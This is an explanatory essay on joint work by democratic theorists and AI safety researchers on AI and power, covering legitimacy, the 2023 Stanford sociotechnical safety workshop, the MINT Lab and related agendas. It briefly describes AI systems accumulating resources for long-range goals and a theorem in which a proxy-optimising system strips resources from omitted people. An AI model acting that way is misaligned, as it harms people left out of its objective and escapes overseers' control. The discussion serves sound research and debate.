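# Joint Work Between Political Theorists and AI Safety Researchers on AI and Power, 2022–2026

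## The two fields and how to judge an exchange between them

AI safety research and democratic theory developed separately. AI safety researchers, many of whom come from computer science, study how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Democratic theorists are philosophers and political scientists who study what justifies collective rule by equals and what makes it workable. Since about 2022, people from both fields have met in workshops, university labs, company experiments and fellowships, and have written together and criticized one another's work. Their common subject is who will hold power as AI systems take over more of the work of companies and governments, and whether anyone else will be able to take it back.

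### AI safety research

AI safety is research on preventing serious harm from AI systems, including the loss of human control over them. In red-teaming, for example, researchers pose as malicious users and try to get a language model to explain how to make a dangerous chemical. Other researchers work on interpretability (finding out what a model computes between input and output), on supervising systems that know more than their supervisors, and on proposals for regulation. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (July 2026) lists topics ranging from system evaluations and loss-of-control risk assessment to verification, which means checking that a system works as specified.

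Researchers disagree about what counts as AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue for including every project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy. They find that many people in the field use a narrower definition in practice. Some mean only catastrophes from future systems. Others treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, whose practitioners identify hazards, estimate how likely each one is and try to reduce the total risk. The choice of definition affects which work on power counts as safety research. On the broad definition, private concentration of power is a safety topic. If only catastrophes count, it is one only in extreme cases. If AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, a philosophical argument about power is not safety research, even if it is relevant.

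Alignment, a large part of the field, means making an AI system pursue the goals or follow the norms that people intend for it. For example, a company may train a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers so that it learns to give the kind of answer the raters preferred. The definition doesn't specify whose intentions count, and this is one of the questions political theorists have taken up.

Safety researchers put great weight on measurement. To test a way of supervising a model that outperforms its supervisor, for example, they can pick tasks on which the model is better than the supervisor but worse than an expert, let the supervisor try the method, and have the expert mark the result. They hope that a method that works there will also work where no expert exists. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that safety work largely assumes that the outcome in question is harmful and that researchers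 can measure whether it has happened. The field also has purely conceptual arguments. The best known, which concerns power held by machines, is that an AI system with almost any long-range goal would have reason to accumulate resources, since resources help with most goals.

Safety papers appear at machine-learning conferences, as preprints and on websites such as the AI Alignment Forum. Governments also sponsor large surveys of the evidence. Over 100 experts contributed to Bengio's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel. Grantmaking bodies and governments fund some of the research, as do the AI companies whose power is in question. *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety*, the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's account of a Stanford workshop, called recent commitments by companies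 and governments "a glut" and reported that speakers criticised the field as too closed to outsiders.

### Democratic theory

Normative democratic theorists try to say when and why democracy is morally desirable, and what principles should guide the design of its institutions. For example, they might ask whether a panel of citizens chosen by lottery should be allowed to make rules that bind people who never voted for it. They draw on political science, sociology, psychology and economics to help answer these moral questions.

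Political theorists' standards of argument look odd to AI safety researchers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* gives an example in its discussion of Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting. If each voter is more likely than not to identify the correct option, and votes sincerely and independently, the probability that the majority is right approaches one as the number of voters grows. Critics accept the mathematics but reply that real voters persuade one another, so their votes are not independent. They also object that, if the theorem applied, a defeated minority would have to accept that it had been mistaken, as well as that it must obey. Safety researchers will recognise the first objection, which is about whether the assumptions hold outside the model. The second is that the theorem's conclusion would leave no room for a loyal opposition,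 which political theorists count as a reason against the argument.

Theorists publish in journals, edited volumes and books, often slowly, though many also post preprints. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, placed a paper on the duty of governing powers to explain themselves in *Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy*, according to the MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy*. The preprint dates from 2022. Universities and research trusts pay for much of this work, which requires time and a library but no access to a frontier model. Fabienne Peter, who writes on political legitimacy, holds a chair at Warwick and started one of her projects on a Leverhulme Trust fellowship, according to Politika's *The Grounds of Political Legitimacy*.

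### Good results and rightful rule

Legitimacy is what makes a power-holder's rule or a decision rightful, which is separate from whether its results are good. A general who seizes a country and then runs honest courts may produce good results without any right to rule. The term concerns what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) calls the basic question of political authority: whether anyone has the right to impose directives on others, and under what conditions.

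"Legitimacy" also has a second meaning, which causes confusion between the two fields. For the sociologist Max Weber, a regime was legitimate if its participants believed in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) separates this descriptive sense from the normative one, on which power must meet some standard of justification. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) uses the descriptive sense when it warns that decisions by opaque systems look arbitrary even when they are correct. A good survey could test whether people see the decisions that way, but not whether a company has the right to make them, because people may trust a ruler who has no right to rule them.

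A case from the COVID-19 pandemic shows what is at stake in the normative sense. Health authorities wanted phone apps that would tell people when they had been near an infected person. To work properly on Android and iOS phones, the apps had to use a Bluetooth protocol from Google and Apple. The two companies chose a decentralised design that protected privacy but could not augment health workers' manual contact tracing. If the protocol worked as designed and leaked nothing, a safety reviewer with a list of hazards could pass it. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) still objects that Google and Apple, whose chief executives voters cannot remove, struck the balance between privacy and public health "for all of us", when the decision belonged to the public health authorities of democracies. He sets aside whether the balance was right.

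Lazar argues that power over other people has to meet three standards. Its ends must be justified (the "what"). Those who hold it must follow proper procedures (the "how"), which means treating like cases alike, giving reasons that people can understand, and submitting to challenge, review and possible dismissal. They must also have the authority to hold it (the "who"). He thinks researchers who concentrate on "aligning" language models or making them "safe" tend to write as if the "what" were enough.

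The same pattern appears in government purchases of AI. Developers use a constitution, a written set of principles, to train a model or guide its behaviour, so a state that buys the model also gets the developer's value judgements. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a working draft of March 2026, describe this as a risk that comes from "alignment working as intended". They acknowledge that buyers can often customise a model and that a country with enough computing power can adapt an openly available one, so the risk is mainly to states that lack the skills or institutions to do either.

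Political philosophers disagree about whether rightful rule requires more than good results. Richard Arneson argues that one person's power over another can be justified only by how well it protects the interests or rights of the person subject to it. On that view, one distribution of power is better than another only if it has better outcomes, and if Google and Apple chose well, there is nothing to complain about. On Joseph Raz's partly similar account, an authority is normally justified if following its directives helps people act better on the reasons they already have. A very capable AI system might meet that condition in some domains. Philip Pettit disagrees with the outcome-based view, holding that a state that imposes a just order in the wrong way is still illegitimate.

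The two views are closer in practice than in theory. Someone who cares only about outcomes still has reason to want accountability, since a company's intentions can change with its owners, as Lazar notes of Twitter in 2022. Lazar concedes that enough good might override his objections to unauthorised power. The two views still differ on whether reliability and benevolence could be enough to justify a system's power. Arneson's argument implies that they could, but most of the theorists who have engaged with AI safety write as if they could not. A safety researcher who doesn't share that premise will find much of what these theorists say irrelevant.

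### Power as the common subject

Lazar defines power as one agent's ability to significantly affect another's interests, options, beliefs and desires when the other cannot do the same in return. He measures it by how strong the effects are, how much of a person's life they touch, and how many people one agent can reach. Automated systems increase all three. For example, the head of the firm behind COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, could affect bail decisions in several American jurisdictions by choosing one definition of fairness over another.

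Concentration of power, in the sense that worries both fields most, means that a small group gains control that elections, courts, markets or protest can no longer check. This goes further than reach, and the COMPAS case falls short of it because a legislature can still forbid the program. A government that could police its cities with autonomous machines would come much closer, because it would no longer need the cooperation of soldiers or officers.

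Gradual disempowerment is the slower route, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation. If a government came to rely on taxes from a few AI companies and collected very little from wages, for instance, its ministers would have less reason each year to listen to wage-earners. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compare this with oil states, which tend to be less accountable to citizens whose taxes they do not need. They add that AI could weaken people's economic, ideological, political and military leverage at once, whereas in the past a group that lost one of these kinds of leverage could often resist by using another. The comparison with oil states makes the mechanism plausible, but it doesn't show how quickly AI would trigger it or whether governments would respond first.

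Safety researchers ask who, if anyone, controls a powerful system, while democratic theorists ask what would make that control rightful. Loss of control concerns both groups because, on Lazar's account, a system that acts beyond its makers' effective control may itself be exercising power, in which case there is no official to question or dismiss.

Still, the questions remain distinct. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who define AI safety about as broadly as anyone, list private concentration of power among its topics, yet say that questions of power and legitimacy "are not naturally posed in the language of harm reduction". These statements are consistent. A researcher can estimate the damage that a concentrated power is likely to do, but the objection to being subject to that power in the first place is not an estimate of damage.

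Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues give a more practical reason for the fields to work together. They argue that somebody has to decide what "safe" means and hold developers to it, and that if AI weakens the institutions that do this, technical safety work loses their support. A safety researcher has to accept less to agree with this argument than with Lazar's, because democratic institutions matter in it as a means to safety. It would therefore no longer hold if an undemocratic body did the job better.

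### What counts as a changed agenda

The useful test of an exchange between fields is agenda change, meaning whether a field, or the people from it who took part, took up a question, method or standing collaboration that they lacked before. Meetings between fields produce a lot of goodwill and shared vocabulary, but these are weak evidence that an exchange succeeded.

| Sign of change | Evidence for it | What falls short |
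|---|---|---|
| New question | Papers, research agendas or calls for proposals on a question absent from the same people's earlier work | An old question with a new introduction |
| New method | Completed work that uses the other field's procedures, such as a citizens' panel run by a safety team or a model evaluation designed by a theorist | A recommendation that somebody should try the method |
| Lasting collaboration | Repeated co-authorship, or posts and grants that outlive the first event | A single panel or workshop report |

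Borrowed words are fairly easy to detect. If a paper on training methods calls its procedure "democratic", and deleting the word would change neither the experiment nor the conclusion, the authors have borrowed only the word.

The best quantitative work on this kind of divide is about a neighbouring one, between AI safety and AI ethics, which studies fairness, accountability and present harms. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measured how often researchers in the two fields wrote together, across 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. It used co-authorship rather than citations because co-authors have to engage with each other's research, while a citation is an unreliable sign that anyone has taken in an idea. In the resulting network, 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one community, and 5 percent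 of the papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the links between the two.

Vocabulary had spread further between the two communities. Among authors with at least two papers, 51 percent had used keywords from both, but one keyword from each was enough to count, so the figure is little evidence of deep engagement. None of these numbers applies directly to democratic theory. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints and covered no philosophy or political science journals, and a field whose members often write alone would look isolated on any measure of co-authorship. For theorists, a direct reply in print is often a better sign of engagement than co-authorship.

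Only joint authorship, shared venues and direct replies count as exchanges between the fields. Most of the much larger literature on AI and democracy involves no such exchange. *Comments on Seth Lazar's 'Algorithmic Governance and Political Philosophy'* (Jørgensen 2023) takes up Lazar's question of what gives some people the right to govern others, but it does not qualify because both writers are philosophers. The draft by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues is a better candidate. Its authors include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell alongside people who work on human rights and democracy. It studies institutions, whereas safety researchers have usually studied models, and this is some evidence of a new question. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also recommend a method, simulating how institutions hold up under large numbers of AI-written submissions, but the recommendation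 does not show that researchers have adopted it.

Even a clear change in someone's work after a meeting does not prove that the meeting caused it. People accept invitations to meetings on subjects that already interest them, and more capable AI systems, new funders and political events can push both fields towards the same question in the same year. Lazar, for example, had posted his preprint on legitimacy and opaque computing systems before he helped to organise the Stanford workshop, so his later writing on the theme can hardly be credited to the workshop. Better evidence would be an author who names the objection that changed a draft, with the earlier version available for comparison, or a grant that would not exist without the event. A comparison with similar researchers who did not attend would be better still. Organisers' accounts of their own influence are less reliable, because their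 next grant may depend on those accounts.

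## The Stanford workshop on sociotechnical AI safety and the MINT Lab, 2023–2026

The Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety took place at Stanford University on 16 and 17 November 2023. Researchers who take a sociotechnical approach study an AI system together with the people, incentives and institutions around it. For example, a researcher who tests a medical chatbot for wrong answers might also ask whether a hospital that buys it will employ fewer nurses to catch the errors. Two Stanford centres, the Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) and the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, hosted and supported the workshop with the Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory (MINT) Lab, which Seth Lazar had founded at the Australian National University (ANU).

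*AI safety on whose terms?*, by Lazar and Alondra Nelson, had already set out the organisers' position in *Science* in July 2023. Nelson, a social scientist, had led the White House team that wrote the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. She and Lazar observed that AI companies claimed to be investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from current systems, and that the British government had just put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced models. They argued that funding and priorities were settling on a technical agenda that could not answer the important questions, and that "only a sociotechnical approach" could limit the dangers of advanced AI.

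The word "only" sounds more exclusive than Lazar seems to intend. In his opening remarks at Stanford, he asked researchers to combine deep technical work with an equally good understanding of incentives and power. A safety researcher who thinks technical work is necessary but insufficient could agree with that. The organisers were similarly conciliatory in their announcement, Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, where they asked for a "more critical, sociotechnical agenda" within AI safety.

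Mike Solana, a vice president at the venture capital firm Founders Fund, objected to widening the definition of AI safety. He told Semafor, in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, that advocates were purposely confusing existential risk with complaints about who appears in generated pictures. His objection has some force against a definition that covers every harm, but much less against research on power, because many people who worry about extinction would also worry about a small group having unchecked control of advanced AI.

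### Who came to Stanford

The organisers invited AI safety researchers and researchers who work on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics in AI (FATE). Few of the FATE researchers were democratic theorists. Political philosophy came mainly from Lazar and from Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind, who holds a doctorate in the subject according to Stanford HAI's *Speakers*. César Valenzuela, one of the two doctoral students who wrote up the proceedings, also works on democratic theory. The workshop was therefore mostly a meeting between AI safety and AI ethics researchers, chaired by political philosophers.

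Each of the twelve talks had a discussant, and Stanford HAI's *November 16 Agenda* shows that some of the pairings were deliberate. Yonadav Shavit of OpenAI responded to Marie-Therese Png, an Oxford researcher who spoke about extreme power imbalances between regions of the world. Tyna Eloundou, also of OpenAI, responded to a talk on how little AI companies disclose. The format obliged people to engage with work from outside their own community. The published record, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024), attributes most questions to "the audience", so readers usually can't tell which community an objection came from.

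The first speaker, Shazeda Ahmed of the University of California, Los Angeles, had studied the safety researchers. She described them as an "epistemic community", a group with its own terminology, key texts and claims to knowledge. She said it overlaps heavily with three movements: effective altruism, whose members try to do the most good they can with their money and careers; longtermism, which gives great weight to the interests of future generations; and the rationalists, an online community interested in better reasoning. She identified four practices that sustain the community.

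- Its members build the community online. They discuss ideas on the forum LessWrong, and organisations such as 80,000 Hours advise newcomers on careers. The AI Alignment Forum accepts contributions only from people its moderators judge to be experts, so it works as a substitute for a journal.
- They forecast AI progress, for instance on the prediction site Metaculus. The field rests on the expectation that much more capable AI is likely within decades, so when progress outruns the forecasts, it helps with recruitment.
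- They produce research, much of it at AI companies or at nonprofits that effective altruists fund. Ahmed considered this the most important of the four.
- They offer large prizes to draw in outsiders, which matters least.

Ahmed argued that one has to understand this culture to evaluate its claims, since its members now work across industry, universities and policy organisations and influence debates about AI everywhere. Her study helps explain why the ideas spread so fast, but it can't show whether they are true, because a close-knit group with its own funders may still be right about the risk. It does support the worry that if most people who study the dangers of AI have similar educations and moral commitments, they may all overlook the same things. Ahmed also suggested that FATE researchers could learn from how well the safety community organises itself.

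### The proxy argument for inclusion

In a talk called "You Can't Have AI Safety Without Inclusion", Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at MIT, turned the worry about who is missing into a mathematical argument. He began with a standard alignment problem, in which people reward what they can measure and get something they did not want. His argument builds on a result about a single person and a single machine that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*.

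In their model, a person cares about *L* features of the world but can describe only *J* of them to the machine, where *J* is smaller than *L*. The rest may be hard to measure, or she may not have thought of them. A state of the world is a list of numbers *s* = (*s*₁, …, *s*_L), one for each feature. Her utility *U*(*s*) rises with every feature. Resources are limited, so a state is possible only if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where *C* also rises with every feature. Each feature has some minimum level *b*. The machine receives a proxy utility function that depends only on the *J* described features, and it changes the world step by step to raise the proxy as high as possible.

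Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if this process settles in a final state, every omitted feature has fallen to its minimum. Suppose an omitted feature were still above its minimum. The machine could lower it and spend the freed resources on a feature that the proxy counts. This would raise the proxy, so the process could not have settled. The machine doesn't need to dislike the omitted feature to do this, because lowering it frees resources that the machine can use elsewhere.

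They add that this alone may not be bad, because the gains elsewhere could be worth the loss. A second theorem gives two conditions under which the person ends up worse off overall, with her utility eventually falling below any given level. First, no feature may go to plus or minus infinity while her utility stays above a fixed level, which rules out offsetting an endless loss in one feature with endless gains in another. Second, the minimum of an omitted feature must be low enough for the loss to reduce her utility that far.

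Their example is a content recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the community's well-being, but include only the first two in the proxy. Total utility rises at first, so a company that judged the system by its first few months would think it had done well. Utility then levels off and drops quickly as the system takes resources from diversity and well-being. The same happens whichever pair of features the designers choose.

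At Stanford, Hadfield-Menell used the same mathematics but, as Stanford HAI's *November 17 Agenda* describes it, had each feature stand for how a different person defines value. A proxy that omits a feature therefore omits a person. The system then takes resources away from the people left out, as well as denying them its benefits, to serve the people the proxy includes. He concluded that technology which aligns an AI system with a single person's or organisation's values is dangerous, and called for research on aligning systems with many people at once.

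For example, suppose Ana, Ben and Cal have 10 units each of a resource, and each values a share at its square root. The total value is 3 × √10, or about 9.5. Somebody then installs a system that maximises √*a* + √*b*, where *a* and *b* are Ana's and Ben's shares, which leaves out Cal's share. The system moves Cal's units to the other two until the split is 15/15/0. Ana and Ben each gain about 0.7, while Cal loses about 3.2. The total falls to 2 × √15, or about 7.7.

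The example combines two separate claims. Cal loses as long as the two who count always prefer a larger share. The *total* falls only if each increase in a share is worth less the more one already has. If everyone valued a share at its size, the total would be 30 both before and after. Political philosophers disagree about whether it makes sense to add up different people's well-being, so the argument is safer if it rests on Cal's complaint alone.

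The damage here also has a limit, because Cal's share can't fall below zero. With square roots, the total stops falling at 7.7. Valenzuela and Harding, in their summary of the argument, write that "mild assumptions" lead to states that are arbitrarily bad, but this is true only if value can fall far enough. If people valued shares at their logarithms, for instance, Cal's value would drop without limit as his share approached zero.

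The argument also depends on what Cal had to begin with. If he had started with nothing, the system would have left him where he was. The argument is therefore most persuasive about systems that can affect things people already have, such as their jobs, their attention or their local water supply. It is less persuasive about a system that only hands out something new, because the people it excludes would be complaining of unfairness rather than harm.

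Audience members also asked how well the formal result applies to real systems, and in particular whether its conclusion holds if the features are not independent. Suppose Ben and Cal live on the same street and both care about the air there. A system that counts Ben's interests will clean the air for Cal too, even though nobody told it that Cal exists. People's interests overlap in many ways, so the theorem's worst case may be rare.

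I think this objection limits the argument without defeating it — though the degree of overlap is an empirical matter that neither side measured.

Overlap in interests protects people in proportion to how closely they resemble those the system counts. People with an unusual language, illness or way of life have fewer neighbours who share their interests, and they are also the most likely to be missing from the data.

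A safety researcher could also accept the theorem and respond to it without including anyone. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell themselves point out that designers can limit how much a machine changes the features left out of its objective. In the example, a rule that nobody's share may fall would keep the split at 10/10/10 without anyone asking Cal what he wanted. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites the theorem among works on limiting how hard a system optimises, not as an argument about participation. This is only one citation, but it suggests that the original technical reading is still in use.

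### Being counted and having a say

The designer could solve Cal's problem by putting √*c* into the formula, where *c* is Cal's share. She could do this on her own, after reading a survey or thinking a little harder. Cal would then be counted and get his 10 units back, but he would have had no part in the decision and no way to reverse it.

He would also depend on the weight she gave him. If the system maximises √*a* + √*b* + *w*√*c*, it gives Cal *w*² units for every unit Ana gets, so he would lose a lot from a modest reduction in his weight.

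| Weight on Cal (*w*) | Split among Ana, Ben and Cal | Total value, everyone counted equally |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 / 10 / 10 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 13.3 / 13.3 / 3.3 | 9.1 |
| 0.1 | 14.9 / 14.9 / 0.15 | 8.1 |
| 0 | 15 / 15 / 0 | 7.7 |

At a weight of 0.1, the designer can truthfully say that her system takes everyone into account, but Cal has almost nothing. In this example, whoever sets the weights has the power, and the theorem does not address who that should be.

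One practical argument for giving Cal a say is that he probably knows his own interests better than the designer does. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, in theory, a person can benefit from the machine if she regularly revises the proxy as she sees what the machine is doing. When many people are affected, somebody has to hold the power to revise the proxy, and it would be reasonable to share it among them. But this argument treats participation as a source of information, so a designer who could predict everyone's wishes accurately enough would no longer need to ask. Most democratic theorists would still object to her deciding alone, because they think people are entitled to a part in decisions that bind them. Hadfield-Menell's argument gives a safety researcher reason to count everyone's interests, but an entitlement to take part in the decision requires a further premise about authority.

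The audience pressed this point after two presentations by AI companies. In STELA, Google DeepMind researchers used focus groups to draw up rules for a model. In Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and a partner organisation asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles. According to Valenzuela and Harding, participants doubted that a study run by a leading developer could produce legitimate results, especially since researchers, not community members, had turned the discussions into rules. They also asked whether advocacy groups had a claim to be present and what role consent played. The STELA speakers acknowledged the concern about private companies leading democratic processes at all.

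Other questions were about disagreement. If a company keeps only principles that have consensus support, it may favour the majority's views. If it doesn't, it has to choose between combining conflicting preferences and training several different models. One suggestion was that people should be able to challenge a model's written principles as citizens challenge a national constitution, through means such as lawsuits and civil disobedience. This would give them a full say, because they could still object after the designers had finished.

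Png's discussion raised the prior question of who belongs in the process, and who decides which people are qualified to contribute. Current users were a poor choice because a technology can affect communities that don't yet have access to it. She recognised that it was unclear which stakeholders from countries that currently have little power could take part. Participants also worried that long consultations could delay justice for the people they were meant to help. The Stanford workshop didn't answer these questions, which are standard in democratic theory, but engineers from three AI companies were present for the discussion.

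### The MINT Lab from 2022 to 2026

Of the hosts, Lazar's lab had the most at stake in the subject, and its record shows how one group of political philosophers moved towards AI safety. The lab's early work was about the power of systems already in use. The first version of Lazar's "Automatic Authorities", from February 2022, argued that companies and weakened states were exercising new kinds of power through automated systems. He lectured on the justification of that power at Harvard in July 2022 and at Stanford in January 2023. Extinction was not a priority for him, and in 2023 he published an essay, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, that critically examined the case for putting existential risk ahead of nearer harms.

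By early 2024 he was giving talks on catastrophic risk. The MINT Lab's events list includes a keynote at the European Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness in February, a named lecture at Purdue University in March, and a workshop at ANU the same month on how AI might cause a catastrophe and what could reduce the danger. According to the lab's posts from that spring, he was asking how people should respond to developers who admit that what they are building could be catastrophic, and how to weigh these risks against more predictable ones when attention and money are limited. He approached the subject as a political philosopher, but he took the possibility of catastrophe seriously. He also raised these questions with fairness researchers, who had often been sceptical of the subject.

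The Stanford organisers had planned further meetings from the start, according to the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's announcement. One was held in June 2024 at the Institute for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro. The lab's list gives the host and subject but no participants or resulting papers, so the meeting's influence is hard to judge. The same month, Andrew Smart, a doctoral student at the lab, and several colleagues ran a session on the meaning of "sociotechnical AI safety" at FAccT, the main conference for FATE researchers. MINT Lab's *What is Sociotechnical AI Safety?* describes it as an attempt to bring in safety engineering and studies of labour, and to treat safety as a political problem as well as a technical one.

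A second follow-up was a retreat from 15 to 18 May 2025 at Kioloa, ANU's coastal campus. MINT Lab's *Sociotechnical AI Safety Retreat at Kioloa Coastal Campus* reports that participants discussed what universities could contribute to safety research, working with a shared definition of it as the effort to understand and mitigate severe risks from advanced AI, especially from systems that operate with significant autonomy from human oversight. This is considerably narrower than the definition Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend, which includes bias and privacy. Lazar and Nelson had asked safety researchers to widen their agenda two years earlier, but most of those researchers would have recognised the definition used at Lazar's retreat as their own.

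The MINT Lab had received money from the safety community by then, or at about that time. In *MINT Lab Secures Grant for Sociotechnical AI Safety Research*, Stone announced a gift of US$480,000 from the Survival and Flourishing donor-advised fund, a charitable account from which donors recommend grants. According to the undated announcement, the gift would support work combining several disciplines with technical research on "direct risks" from AI systems that operate without immediate human supervision, which is close to the wording of the Kioloa definition.

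The lab had other funders, so the gift doesn't show that the donor set its agenda. The Templeton World Charity Foundation gave about US$1 million, roughly twice as much, for research on language model agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Stone's *MINT Secures ~USD1m Grant for Language Model Agents Research* lists proposals for a safe and decentralised economy of such agents among the project's aims. Schmidt Sciences gave a further US$50,000 for workshops, including one at Kioloa. Google and OpenAI have also supported Lazar's research, according to Johns Hopkins University's *Seth Lazar*. That is a potential conflict of interest when he writes about the power of AI companies, though nothing in his published positions looks especially favourable to them.

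Some dates on the lab's list conflict with other pages, which makes the order of events hard to establish. The list gives January 2024 for Lazar's appointment as an adviser to the Knight First Amendment Institute, where he commissioned a series of essays, but the institute's *Seth Lazar Joins Knight Institute as Senior AI Advisor* (2024) announced it on 2 August. The list also gives January 2025 for the lab's move to Johns Hopkins University. But Johns Hopkins says Lazar was at Google DeepMind before he joined, and the lab's list dates that six-month visit to June 2025. A MINT Lab page with an entry from 27 November 2025 still places the lab at ANU. The lab more likely moved around the end of 2025 or the beginning of 2026, well after the Kioloa retreat.

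At Johns Hopkins the lab has three projects. "Normative competence" concerns whether AI systems can recognise moral reasons and act on them. "Governing agents" covers what rules and institutions AI agents need, and how to stop a few platforms from controlling those agents. "Post-AGI political philosophy" is about how people should live together politically once powerful AI exists. The lab notes that artificial general intelligence has already arrived under some definitions, since current systems can do a substantial share of the work people do on a computer. But the project focuses on future systems without the shortcomings of current ones.

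Lazar introduces this programme in *Navigating the AGI Reckoning* with the question "What if AGI doesn't kill us all?" He warns against dismissing the possibility that it will, but concentrates on the other case because he thinks preventing extinction through governance is mostly a matter of political will and competent execution, which leaves a philosopher little to do. He makes an exception for technical alignment, which he finds very interesting. He defines an aligned system as one that responds appropriately to the reasons that apply to it, whether or not these match what its users intend.

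Lazar directly challenges safety policy, arguing that the risks of advanced AI give governments and companies a reason to centralise authority, and that doing so might avoid the worst outcomes but badly damage liberal democracy. He would rather build AI agents that act for the individual user. This proposal reduces the power of large platforms, but it isn't obvious that it also deals with catastrophic risk, since many independently controlled agents are harder to monitor or shut down than a few. The main open question in his programme, which he acknowledges is unresolved, is whether safety and decentralisation are compatible.

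### What changed, and what could explain it

The lab's agenda did change, judged by whether it took up a new question, adopted a new method and formed lasting collaborations. Lazar's listed papers from 2021 and 2022 did not cover catastrophic risk or life after AGI. The lab now tests language models itself. In January 2026, for example, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar proposed judging models on the quality of their moral reasoning as well as their verdicts. Lazar's earlier co-authors on the lab's list were mostly philosophers, but he later wrote with computer scientists who had been at Stanford. He joined a 2024 paper on openly available models led by Rishi Bommasani, and a 2025 paper on infrastructure for AI agents led by Alan Chan, who had been Ahmed's discussant. Gabriel co-authored a 2026 paper on alignment.

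Much has also stayed the same. The concern about platforms that control everyone's agents is recognisably the one in "Automatic Authorities", applied to newer technology. But "sociotechnical AI safety", once one of the lab's four research themes, is no longer the name of any of its projects.

The workshop is a plausible but uncertain cause of the co-authorship. Bommasani told the audience in November 2023 that his work on open models was already in progress, and the paper came out only three months later. Lazar attributes the new questions to the speed of AI progress. He writes that anyone shown today's coding agents in 2022 would have called them AGI, and he names successive models as turning points. He also had other routes to the subject, including a workshop on democracy and AI with the Carnegie Endowment in the same month as Stanford, membership of Danielle Allen's research group at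 Harvard, and his months at Google DeepMind. The two-day Stanford workshop alone is therefore not a credible explanation for the new questions.

The safety researchers' later work offers less evidence of change. Hadfield-Menell was already making the argument for inclusion before the workshop, which gave it an audience. Chan later co-organised a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in December 2024. *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR)* (Anwar, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) lists dialogue between the safety and FATE communities as one of the NeurIPS workshop's aims. That workshop continued the effort to bring the same two groups into contact, but political theory had no special place in it.

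The most promising candidate is a research agenda that two other participants, Nathan Lambert and Julian Michael, wrote with twelve colleagues, several of them established safety researchers. In *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, Curtis, Iyer and colleagues (2025) make fifteen proposals, several of which could have come from a democratic theorist. They want experiments on which forms of deliberation produce robust agreement, and research on democratic decision-making across borders. They state that formal methods for combining preferences can't settle who has a say or how to weigh different people's views, which are the questions the theorem leaves open. They also insist that deliberative processes need real power over decisions about AI.

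Curtis and colleagues cite Lazar and Nelson's article, so its idea did reach them, but they report that most of their discussions took place at a different meeting, the 2023 workshop of the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. They left out proposals that did not involve novel research, and give the creation of new public institutions as an example. This filter is sensible in a field that rewards research papers, but it excludes much of what a theorist of democracy would want to see happen.

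The term has spread well beyond the people who met at Stanford, and it was in use before they met. CASMI's *Measuring Safety in Artificial Intelligence* describes a July 2023 workshop, held by a Northwestern University centre, on sociotechnical approaches to measuring AI safety. By March 2026 the term had become a category for grants, when the Canadian research organisation CIFAR awarded over $1 million to eight projects on what Davidson (2026), in *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*, calls sociotechnical challenges. People sometimes use the term to mean different things. In *Sociotechnical AI safety*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker argues that safety is expensive and benefits everyone, so no company has enough reason to pay for it. Lazar would agree, but a government could solve that problem with a tax or a regulation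 without answering his question about who has the right to decide.

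## Workshops and journals run by scholars of democracy, 2022–2026

Scholars of democracy have also invited AI researchers to contribute to the workshops and publications they run. The most regular is the International Workshop on Reimagining Democracy (IWORD), which Bruce Schneier, a security technologist long based at the Harvard Kennedy School, has convened every December since 2022. The *Journal of Democracy* and Danielle Allen's lab at Harvard have published essays on the same subject.

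### The workshop on reimagining democracy

Schneier founded the workshop with five others, including the political scientist Henry Farrell and the historian Ada Palmer, according to IWORD's *International Workshop on Reimagining Democracy 2022*. He asked participants to pretend they were forming a new country with no precedents to respect. Schneier (2022) wrote in *Recreating Democracy* that representative government was the best that politicians could invent in the mid-eighteenth century, when travel and communication were difficult. He wanted to know what people would invent now. For example, he asked whether there would still be any point in having representatives if an AI system could find the best balance of every voter's preferences.

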